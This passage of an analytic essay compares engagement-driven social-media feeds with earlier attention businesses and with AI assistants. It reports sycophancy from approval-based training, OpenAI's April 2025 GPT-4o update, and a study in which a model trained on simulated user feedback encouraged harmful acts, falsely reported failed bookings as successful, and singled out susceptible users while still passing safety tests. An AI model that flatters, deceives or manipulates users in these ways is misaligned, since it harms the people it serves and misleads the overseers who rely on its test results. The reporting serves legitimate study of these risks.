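They also cite a study of the introduction of cable television in Israel. Before cable, 28% of viewers agreed that they often watched more than they intended to, and a year later 41% did. The share who agreed that watching was often a waste of time rose from 24% to 36%. A wider choice of programmes was enough to produce these changes, without any system that learned about the viewers.

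### Muzak, slot machines, cigarettes and Ford

Television offered everyone the same programmes. Some other businesses influenced people in ways more like feeds do, but none had as wide a reach.

Muzak, an American company founded in 1934, sent music by wire to factories and offices, and later to shops and lifts. It scored each piece for how stimulating it was, based on features such as tempo and instruments. It then arranged the pieces in blocks of about fifteen minutes that built from calm to lively, followed by silence. The company called this Stimulus Progression and timed the strongest blocks for mid-morning and mid-afternoon, when workers tended to tire. It claimed that this raised output, but much of the evidence came from the company itself.

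A Muzak programmer ordered items by a score to change how people behaved, which is roughly what a ranking does. But the score described only the music, not the listener, and everyone in the room heard the same tune. The employer chose and paid for the music, and workers who disliked it couldn't turn it off. Passengers in Washington objected to another company's radio broadcasts on buses and streetcars, but the Supreme Court allowed the broadcasts in 1952. Justice Felix Frankfurter recused himself because he disliked the broadcasts too much to trust his own judgment.

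Machine gambling is the closest precedent in design. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and people in the industry in Las Vegas. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), she reports that many regular players wanted to stay in what they called the "zone", where worries and the passing of time disappear, rather than to win. A big win could even annoy them by interrupting it. The industry designed its machines for "time on device". On modern machines, a computer chip determines the result and the reels only display it, so the designer can show near misses more often than a mechanical machine would.

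Casinos also learned about individuals. A player who inserts a loyalty card gives the casino a record of every bet. Schüll describes software that estimated when a losing player was about to give up, so that an employee could offer her a voucher to keep her playing. Casinos were already using these systems in Facebook's early years.

The comparison with slot machines has limits. A gambler usually has to go to the machine, regulators test it, and the casino can't quietly change the odds during a game. Losing money also gives people a clear reason to stop. Williams writes that slot machines bring in over a billion dollars a day in the United States. That would be more than $365 billion a year, several times what American casinos earn, so the figure probably refers to the money players stake, most of which the machines pay back.

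Cigarette makers used the blend, the additives and the filter to control how much nicotine reached the smoker. Tiny holes in the filters of "light" cigarettes gave low readings on testing machines, but smokers made up the difference by drawing harder or covering the holes with their fingers. In 2006 a US federal judge found that the companies had designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction. More than 40% of American adults smoked in 1965, and many smoked twenty or more a day.

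People certainly smoked more than they wished to. Frey and colleagues cite work by Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan, the latter one of the economists behind the moreishness model, which found that people likely to smoke were happier when cigarette taxes were higher. But cigarettes deliver a drug and often kill the smoker. A company can also design a feed to keep people coming back, but the harm may be far smaller.

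The Ford Motor Company went furthest into people's private lives. In 1914 it began paying many of its workers five dollars a day, about twice their earlier pay. Roughly half of this was a "share of profits" that went only to those who lived as the company thought they should. Investigators from its Sociological Department visited workers at home to ask about their savings, drinking, marriages and lodgers, and to see how clean the rooms were. A worker who failed lost the extra pay until he reformed, and if he didn't reform, he eventually lost his job. Immigrants had to attend English lessons.

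Unlike the companies that run feeds, Ford told its workers what it wanted them to become. Some of them probably wanted to drink less and save more, so Ford's goals may have been closer to theirs than a watch-time target is to users' goals. Even so, a stranger inspected their bedrooms. The company wound the department down in the early 1920s, and Henry Ford wrote soon afterwards that paternalism had no place in industry.

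### Which properties are new

The table sets these businesses beside a modern feed. The entries are rough, and several of the businesses changed a good deal over time.

| | Reach | Hours a day | Fit to the individual | Speed of adjustment to reactions | Visibility to others | Ease of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Sun*, 1830s | One city | Time to read four pages | None | A day or more, from sales | Full: one paper for everyone | Easy |
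| Network television | Nearly a whole country | Over two (US, 1995) | None | Weeks or months, from ratings | Full: one schedule for everyone | Easy to switch off, hard to cut down |
| Muzak | Many workplaces | The working day | Fitted to the workplace | Slow | Everyone in the room hears it | Only by leaving the room |
| Slot machines | People who visit casinos | Several, for heavy players | Offers based on each player's record | Minutes, for some offers | Regulators test machines, but player records are private | Easy for most, very hard for some |
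| Cigarettes | Over 40% of US adults in 1965 | Doses all day | Smokers adjust their own dose | Months or years, for a new design | Smoking is visible, but the design was secret | Very hard |
| Ford's Sociological Department | One company's workers | The shift, plus rules for home life | A file on each worker | Weeks or months, between visits | Workers knew the rules | Only by giving up high pay |
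| Social media feeds | 3.64 billion people a day on Meta's apps | Over two | A different feed for each person | Within a visit | Almost nobody sees another person's feed | Free, but habit and friends hold people back |

A generation ago, people spent at least as much time watching television as they now spend on feeds, and they regretted some of it. Feeds are also much easier to leave than some other things on the list. Nobody who closes Instagram loses half their pay or goes through drug withdrawal, though the students who would pay to have TikTok removed from their campus show that leaving can be hard when others stay.

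The reach of today's platforms is new only in its worldwide scale. Williams points out that when he wrote, Facebook had more users than English had speakers. But Globo in Brazil and Mediaset in Italy each reached almost everyone in their country, and with a single set of stories. For anyone worried about a company moving a whole nation in one direction, Italian television is a better precedent than the slot machine.

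Earlier companies also tailored what they did to individuals and reacted to them quickly, but only on a small scale. Ford had to pay investigators to learn about each worker in detail. A casino could respond to a player within minutes if it had someone on the floor to send over. Businesses that reached millions of people sent them all the same thing. Software lets a company reach millions and still tailor what each person sees, because choosing posts for one more person costs almost nothing.

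The medieval Catholic Church may have come closest to this combination. From 1215 it expected every adult to confess in private at least once a year, which let it reach most of western Europe and still advise people on their individual sins. This required a priest in every parish, and the Church might adjust its advice to a person only once a year. It was also open about its purpose. Williams thinks that inherited religious habits often helped people attend to what mattered to them, and that losing those habits has left people to set limits for themselves.

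Feeds differ from earlier mass media most clearly in their visibility. When Mediaset's news favoured Berlusconi, anyone in Italy could see it on television, and researchers could later count the minutes of coverage. A feed reaches as many people as a broadcaster but shows each of them something different, and a parent or a regulator can't see what it showed someone else. The researchers in the X and Facebook studies therefore had to install browser extensions or ask people to share their screens.

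Williams is therefore right that no earlier company had the whole combination, though each part has good analogues. The evidence doesn't yet show whether the combination gives a company more influence. Mediaset's early viewers still voted differently more than twenty years later, while the experiments on feeds lasted a few weeks or months and mostly found small effects on opinion. But the television studies measure the arrival of a whole medium, and the feed experiments mostly measure a change in ranking for people who had used the platform for years. A fair comparison would need places that got ranked feeds at different times. Facebook did spread from one American college to the next from 2004, but it had no news feed until 2006, and by the time its software was choosing most of what people saw, hardly any town still lacked access to Facebook.

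## Do AI assistants repeat the problem?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes a new answer each time someone asks, whereas a feed can only show what somebody has already posted. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), so feeds are no longer the only software that reaches so many people and tailors what it shows to each of them.

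Users also start by telling an assistant their goal, information that a feed lacks. They are like the driver in James Williams's GPS comparison, who enters a destination. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a blood test, for example, can often tell whether the answer helped.

A request leaves a lot out, though. A man who asks whether his business plan is good wants a business that survives, but he would also enjoy hearing that the plan is brilliant. OpenAI can't wait five years to see whether the business survives, so it has to judge the answer by something it can measure sooner, such as whether he tapped the thumbs-up button. Approval is a proxy with many of the same weaknesses as clicks in a feed.

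### How approval can reward flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its models. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour, much as the weights in a ranking score shape a feed.

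Researchers call the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy "sycophancy". An invented example shows how it can arise. Suppose expert reviewers score a candid critique of the business plan 0.8 for usefulness and a flattering reply 0.4. Users approve of the critique 50% of the time and of the flattery 80% of the time. The reward is the usefulness score plus a weight times the approval rate.

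| Weight on approval | Reward for the critique | Reward for the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 1.2 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| 1.4 | 1.50 | 1.52 |

If two teams each make a change that adds 0.2 to the weight, either change looks harmless when tested alone. Together they give the flattering answer the higher reward, even though users and reviewers judge answers as they did before.

Dropping approval altogether would throw away useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

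### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. The company's engineers had made many candidate versions and A/B tested the best few on some users. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back the next day, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

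A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried an update called HH and thought it was too eager to praise users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

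OpenAI traced the failure to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The tests it required a model to pass before release did not include one for sycophancy, though its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

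The testers' approval and the public's complaints are less contradictory than they look, because a compliment that is pleasant at first may grate after many repetitions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of OpenAI's first explanation, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. But the complaints came from the most vocal users, so they don't show what most people thought.

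The problem also predated HH. ChatGPT showed people two answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI had used their choices to train GPT-4o. One person who worked on the model told the *Wall Street Journal* that this produced a "wow" increase in daily users, in a report reposted by Low (2025) as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff had warned that overusing such data could make the model unsafe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered even the version that the company restored in April too sycophantic.

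Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Many people in a group that large would have become ill without a chatbot, and neither figure shows how many.

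### Training on simulated users

Five months before the update, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model on user approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Carroll had also worked on the simulations of preference shifts in recommender systems. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the approved and disapproved answers and began again.

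They chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

- Users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them.
- Users asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed out of their sight.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something risky asked for advice.
- Users asked political questions that gave away their own opinions.

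Harmful behaviour emerged in all four within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training went on. The therapist encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of the trip. The adviser left out the dangers of what users were considering, and the political assistant agreed with even the most extreme views.

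Not everyone would applaud a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% of users would. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

So small a group is enough because treating it differently raises total approval. In 1,000 conversations, 20 would be with susceptible users. If these users approve only of encouragement and the others approve only of sound advice, a model that gives everyone sound advice earns 980 approvals. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of earns all 1,000. A company that tracked average approval would see a 2% improvement, which is larger than the gains from many changes that platforms willingly release.

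The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, had little effect on the therapist's behaviour. It did improve the therapist's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking experiment, though, this stopped the false claims of success but left the assistant steering users away from booking, which is harder to notice. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no change even in the worst models, and found no difference when only 2% of users were susceptible.

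All the users were simulated, and they approved of harmful answers because the researchers had set them up to do so. Williams and colleagues concede that the risky-advice experiment is unrealistic. Realism matters less in the booking experiment, since a real customer couldn't see that a booking had failed either. The researchers found similar problems in a larger model with 27 billion parameters, but that is still small compared with the systems behind commercial assistants.

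The GPT-4o update showed a milder form of the problem in a real product. OpenAI caught it within days, partly because everyone could see the flattery and joke about it. If a model flattered only one user in fifty, the problem would be harder to catch because most users would have nothing to report.

### Minutes and return visits

OpenAI says it does not try to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and announces reminders to take a break during long sessions. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promises, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

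Reporters who have seen or heard about OpenAI's internal goals describe goals for how many people come back, but no target for minutes. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", which include the kind of feedback that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI carefully balances user feedback with expert review and testing.

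OpenAI is open about tracking return visits, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. They often are, but like high watch time, frequent return visits can reflect dependence as well as satisfaction. HH did well on this measure. OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still train its models to make people dependent.

OpenAI has sometimes acted against the metric. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering, and users who missed the old model protested. Altman restored it for paying subscribers, but OpenAI then decided to retire it for good on 13 February 2026. About 0.1% of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be around 100,000 people. One user had told Altman to count such strong bonds as a measure of success. If the standard is what people endorse on reflection, that testimony has some weight, although the model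 had helped to create the attachment.

### Subscriptions and advertisements

OpenAI earns no more when a subscriber on a flat monthly fee talks for longer, and it has to pay for the computing power each answer uses. It does benefit from whatever stops subscribers from cancelling, whether that is usefulness or attachment. Cancellations were still a problem in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). CTech's *Code red* reports that the company has also planned to shift its focus towards coding tools and business customers. An employer who pays for finished code has no reason to want its staff to spend extra time with the assistant.

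But most users pay nothing, and in February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to some of them. By October the ads ran in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The ads appear on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. Free users can opt out in exchange for fewer messages a day.

At the end of August, OpenAI's ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, about 2.5% of the company's total according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. That is about $1 a year for each weekly user, while Meta earns roughly $70 a year for each daily user of its apps. OpenAI depends far less on advertising than Meta does, but it has much more room to increase its ad revenue.

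Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what a user wants from several turns of the conversation, and that advertisers bid for the ad space in an auction. More answers create more places for ads, just as more time on a feed does. But an ad is worth most when it is shown to someone who is about to buy something, and OpenAI's rules keep ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. A user who spends hours confiding in ChatGPT late at night would therefore earn OpenAI little directly.

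An assistant's maker may also be tempted to change the answer itself to favour a sponsor, for example by including the sponsor's hot sauce in a recipe. OpenAI says that ads never influence answers, and that it labels ads and keeps them separate from answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that regulators could require regular independent audits and make companies separate the teams that optimise ads from those that align the models. OpenAI has also begun testing agents sponsored by businesses, which may make it harder to distinguish an ad from an answer.

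Benji Shomair, who is in charge of making money from ChatGPT, says that OpenAI puts user trust first, value to users second and advertisers third. He also says in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* that OpenAI refuses some of its partners' requests. Competition may help keep OpenAI to that order. Anthropic, which has resisted putting ads in its assistant, Claude, mocked the idea in Super Bowl commercials in 2026. Claude's daily downloads rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, though some people may have downloaded it just because they liked the commercials.

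### Companions and generated video

Some companies sell a chatbot as a friend or partner, so customers are paying for time with it. According to figures cited by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants such as ChatGPT, and one companion service, Character.AI, receives 20,000 queries a second.

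Companies can easily turn dependence on these products into revenue. Replika, a companion app that once ran on OpenAI's technology, began charging for erotic messages, and distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

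Feeds of AI-generated video combine the two technologies. Meta and OpenAI each launched one in September 2025, OpenAI's in an app called Sora. People typed descriptions, software turned them into short clips, and a recommender system chose which clips each user saw. In principle, a company could generate each clip to suit the person watching instead of choosing from existing ones. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), OpenAI has since started to wind Sora down as part of a retreat from side projects. That decision is little evidence either way about whether people would watch such a feed for long.

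### Four weeks of conversation

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, ran a controlled study of how regular chatbot use affects people. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have used ChatGPT more and also ended the month lonelier. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists two main research questions as fixed in advance, and these concerned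 the type of voice and the topic of conversation rather than heavy use.

The random assignment gives better evidence about the effects of design. People assigned the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Speaking takes longer than reading, which may explain some of the gap with text. Among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text, but the advantage faded with heavier use. This second comparison is less reliable because the voice itself affected how long people used the chatbot, so people with equal minutes in different groups may already have differed.

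Loneliness fell slightly across all the groups over the four weeks, and so did socialising. No group went without a chatbot for comparison, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The Facebook experiments avoided this problem by paying a random group to stay off the site, and researchers could do the same with heavy chatbot users.

The study also provides little evidence about extreme cases. Its heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, while some of the people in the *Times* investigation talked to ChatGPT for many hours. At the rate OpenAI found among its users, a sample of 981 would include, on average, fewer than one person with signs of psychosis or mania.

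## Can a feed serve the goals people state?

People tell ChatGPT what they want each time they use it, whereas companies that run feeds mostly guess. But these companies can ask users about what the feed shows them and rank by their answers, look for signs in users' behaviour that a visit was worthwhile, or give users controls. Some researchers have built software that steers a feed for its user. Platforms have tested surveys, quality scores and cuts in notifications on large numbers of users. One of the steering tools has had a field trial with 15 people. The ideas about return visits and about users training a feed themselves exist only as mathematical models.

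### Ranking by more than engagement

Much of the public evidence comes from the workshop of 18 experts whose views on surveys Milli's team cited. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) wrote up the discussion in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, noting which claims had public evidence and which rested on the participants' word.

Some of this evidence favours the platforms. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site fell by 3% within ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election study, the drop averaged 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Jonathan Stray, who helped write up the workshop, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product for months or years benefit from it. That is probably true of most users,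 but people also return out of habit or because their friends are there.

A company can keep engagement in its ranking score and add other terms, such as a prediction of how a user would answer a survey question like "Is this post worth your time?" YouTube's ranking includes predicted survey answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. One reported a correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's real answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

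Survey wording also matters. When asked if a post was worth their time, most people give it 4 or 5 out of 5, so the ratings do little to show which posts they valued most. YouTube has used a scale with three grades of praise between "not good" and "absolutely outstanding".

Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for the experts' view that survey answers help to keep people coming back.

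The evidence is better for quality scores, which rate an item the same for every viewer. One might estimate how likely a post is to be clickbait, for example. The table shows two tests of quality scores and one of notifications. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on what companies have learned from long experiments, reports the notification test.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
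|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality scores from some users' ranking | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent some users only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher than the comparison group's after a year |

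In each case the early result favored the wrong version. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before releasing it, so they could easily have rejected both improvements and kept the feed with more clickbait. *Evaluating for the long term* estimates that on social media a change in ranking takes about a month to show half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect builds up smoothly, a two-week test shows little more than a quarter of it.

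Academics have also tested a different ranking on users of Bluesky, a smaller rival of X. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the new feed limited the influence of the few extreme users who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. People with the new feed saw less toxic content, and after an election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with an engagement-based feed did. The experiment lasted only two months, and Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

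### Who decides what is trashy?

The main objection to quality scores is that an engineer who marks down "trashy" videos overrules the people who were watching them. A football fan could object in the same way to an engineer who preferred piano lessons. YouTube could reply that its viewers ended up watching more, so the change suited them, judging by their behaviour. But average watch time can rise even if people who love tabloid videos now get a worse feed.

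Surveys don't fully avoid the problem, because users supply the answers but the company chooses the question. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a change it already wanted to make. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The company may have been right about those posts, but describing the result as simply what users asked for would be misleading.

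Every ranking involves such judgments, since someone also has to decide how much a reply counts. Defaults matter too. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a court case, compared two ways of letting people hide the number of likes. The share of people who hid the numbers was 0.72% when they had to turn the feature on themselves and 35% when Meta turned it on for them. About a third of people seem to accept whichever setting they are given. The other two-thirds switched the numbers back on, which suggests that people will undo a default they dislike if they can find the switch.

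Paternalism is easier to defend when people can see what a company has chosen for them and reverse it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals from outside experts, would let users tailor their feeds and switch between recommender systems, and would give minors a default designed for long-term value. It would also require platforms to withhold design changes from some users for at least 12 months and publish the overall results. The institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests that outsiders survey users about regret and loss of self-control. Such surveys would at least let users judge whether a company's idea of quality had served them.

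### Fewer notifications, more time

Facebook's notification test is encouraging because the time people spent on Facebook fell at first but later recovered. One likely reason is that people who receive many trivial alerts learn to ignore them all.

Other tests on real users support the same conclusion. Meta (2022) describes a model for Instagram that estimates how much difference each notification makes, since many people would have opened the app anyway. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) reports a test of software that learned to take into account the later effects of each notification. The best version sent fewer notifications, people opened a larger share of them, and the number of daily users rose.

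Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that gives repetitive alerts lower scores, such as several about the same person's posts. Instagram sent far fewer alerts, and people clicked on a larger share of them. This is weaker evidence than Facebook's year-long test, because the share would also have risen if Instagram had just dropped the alerts that nobody clicked on.

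All these tests used the company's own measures of success. Users who wanted a quieter phone got one, but those who wanted to spend less time on Facebook may have spent more.

Companies often worry that serving users' goals at the expense of engagement will lose them revenue to rivals. The long tests suggest that part of this conflict is between this month's revenue and next year's, and that a patient company can avoid that part. Feeds can serve some other goals with little loss of engagement. The new rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge barely changed the time people spent, and its organisers called their summary *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, though they concede that the effect on polarisation was small.

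Patience doesn't help users who want to spend less time on the platform. In the phone experiment, people who could set limits cut their use by 16%. Meta would lose about $10 billion a quarter if its users did the same and its revenue fell in proportion. The real loss would probably be smaller, because advertisers may get little from minutes that people regret. But a rival with a more tempting feed could take some of the time Meta gave up, just as people spent more time on Reddit when an extension hid toxic posts elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues describe no test in which a platform set out to reduce overuse.

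### Looking at when people come back

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a company sees how long people stay but can't tell how much of the session was impulse. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta propose looking at when people return instead. They assume that a useful visit keeps bringing someone back for a long time, while the pull of an impulsive one soon fades. Psychologists use "System 2" to mean slow, deliberate thinking, as opposed to the fast impulses of "System 1".

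They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a kind of formula that seismologists use for aftershocks. Each visit makes another more likely for a while:

rate of visits = usual rate + sum over past visits of (impulse effect + usefulness effect)

Each effect equals αβe^(−βs), where s is the time since the visit, α is the average number of extra visits it prompts directly, and β is how quickly the effect fades. In most of their tests, Agarwal and colleagues set β to 4 for impulse and 1 for usefulness. Suppose time is in days, and 1,000 moreish sessions prompt about 400 extra visits in total, as do 1,000 useful ones.

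| Time since the session | Extra visits after moreish sessions | Extra visits after useful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 hours | 253 | 88 |
| 6 to 24 hours | 140 | 164 |
| After 24 hours | 7 | 147 |

A company that looked only at the first six hours would prefer the moreish sessions. After a day, the useful sessions bring back about 20 times as many people as the moreish ones. The company can compare these patterns with what each session contained to estimate a user's taste for moreish items separately from her taste for useful ones, then rank items only by her taste for useful ones. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this works with enough data if the effects of moreish and useful items fade at different speeds and the sessions are varied enough.

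The method was tested only on synthetic data generated with the same formula. Ranking by estimated usefulness gave the simulated user the most benefit possible. Ranking by a mixture of both tastes gave her only about half as much, even when the tastes conflicted only slightly. Real people may not behave like the simulated user.

It also needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a company could pool the records of people who behave alike.

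Habit is a more serious problem. When the researchers made the two effects fade equally fast, the method could no longer separate the user's tastes. In the phone experiment, past use affected later use for weeks, so the method might treat a strong habit as a sign of lasting value. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave out long-term addictive behaviour, but people with such behaviour most need a company to distinguish habit from lasting value.

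### Buttons that few people press

A company could avoid much of this guesswork by letting people set the feed themselves, but few people use the controls they have. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users use any control except the follow button. One had raised that share as much as tenfold by making its controls more prominent.

The few people who use controls still provide useful information. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the small "X" in the corner of a post to train a model that predicts what people will dislike. After Facebook added these predictions to its ranking, people's ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and highly shared inflammatory posts became 8–10% less common.

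People may also ignore the buttons because pressing them seems to do little. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind Firefox, tested YouTube's buttons with volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The extension passed some of their rejections on to YouTube and withheld others, and Mozilla compared the recommendations that followed. The buttons helped somewhat, but YouTube kept recommending many videos like the ones people had rejected. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, also cite research suggesting that negative feedback has limited impact on YouTube.

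Since then, companies have begun to offer controls in plain language, such as Facebook's typed requests. In December 2025, Instagram started showing people the topics it thinks they like and letting them change the list. Some experts at the workshop had expected AI to make such controls possible. Others doubted that people who won't press a button would type a request. It also isn't clear how long a typed request keeps affecting the feed once someone goes back to watching what they always watched.

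Simpler tools can help people who want to use a feed less. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) tested two on Facebook users. One reminded people of their goal when they visited, and the other removed the newsfeed. Among people who got reminders, median daily visits fell from 29.4 before the test to 9.8 after the reminders stopped. People who lost the newsfeed said they browsed it less passively when it returned. Both results are comparisons with the same people's earlier use, so other changes in their lives may explain part of the difference.

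### A feed that asks for second thoughts

Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Its designers wanted to learn people's reflective preferences without making them leave the feed for a settings page. A user names a topic and marks it "see more" or "avoid". If she dislikes a video game clip after watching several, Compass offers to add video games to the list. When Compass can't determine whether a video fits a preference, it prompts her to say while the video plays. It also shows her summaries of what she has been watching.

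Compass then acts on her answers. If fewer than 6% of the videos in her feed over 48 hours match a topic she wants, it searches for that topic and plays and likes some videos in a background tab. YouTube's software records this as her own engagement and should recommend more videos on that topic. If that doesn't work quickly enough, Compass inserts matching videos directly into her feed. It also removes videos she wants to avoid before she sees them.

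Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people for ten days. Seven others had a version in which they had to open a settings page to change their preferences or realign the feed.

| | Compass | Settings page only |
|---|---|---|
| Videos that matched a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |

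The difference in the last row shows how much effort matters. One person who had the settings page forgot the software existed. Both groups found their version about equally easy to use, so the questions in the feed don't seem to have annoyed people much.

Compass added some of the matching videos itself, which makes the result in the first row less surprising. People with Compass felt more in control of their feeds. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but with only 15 participants, these last two differences could easily be due to chance. The participants came from a university population, were recruited through personal connections, and used Compass on computers for up to five half-hour sessions.

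Goals also change, so a feed shouldn't hold people to old requests. Compass deals with this by asking again, which is probably the right approach, though users may tire of the questions and stop answering.

Its users mostly wrote down topics, such as restaurants in New York, and seldom mentioned how long they wanted to watch or how compulsively they scrolled. A feed of videos about someone's favourite subjects can still keep her up until one in the morning.

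YouTube also has reasons to block this kind of software if many people adopt it. Views from a background tab make its data less accurate, and advertisers don't want to pay for ads that no one sees.

### Planning five videos ahead

People can also try to train a feed by skipping what they don't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out how much foresight this takes.

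The user's deliberate self decides whether to start a video, and her impulsive self decides how long she watches. Tempting videos hold her attention longer, but she gets more value from useful ones. The algorithm is designed to maximize viewing time. It first shows her tempting videos because most other users prefer them, and it learns what kind of user she is from what she starts and what she skips.

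Suppose a tempting video is worth 8 to her and a useful one is worth 10. If she accepts everything, she gets 8 each time. If she skips the first tempting video, she gets nothing from that recommendation, but the algorithm identifies her and shows her useful videos from then on.

| Recommendations so far | Total value if she accepts everything | Total value if she skips the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
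| 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 48 | 50 |
| 20 | 160 | 190 |

Skipping pays only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead. In general, the number is:

value of a useful video / (value of a useful video − value of a tempting video)

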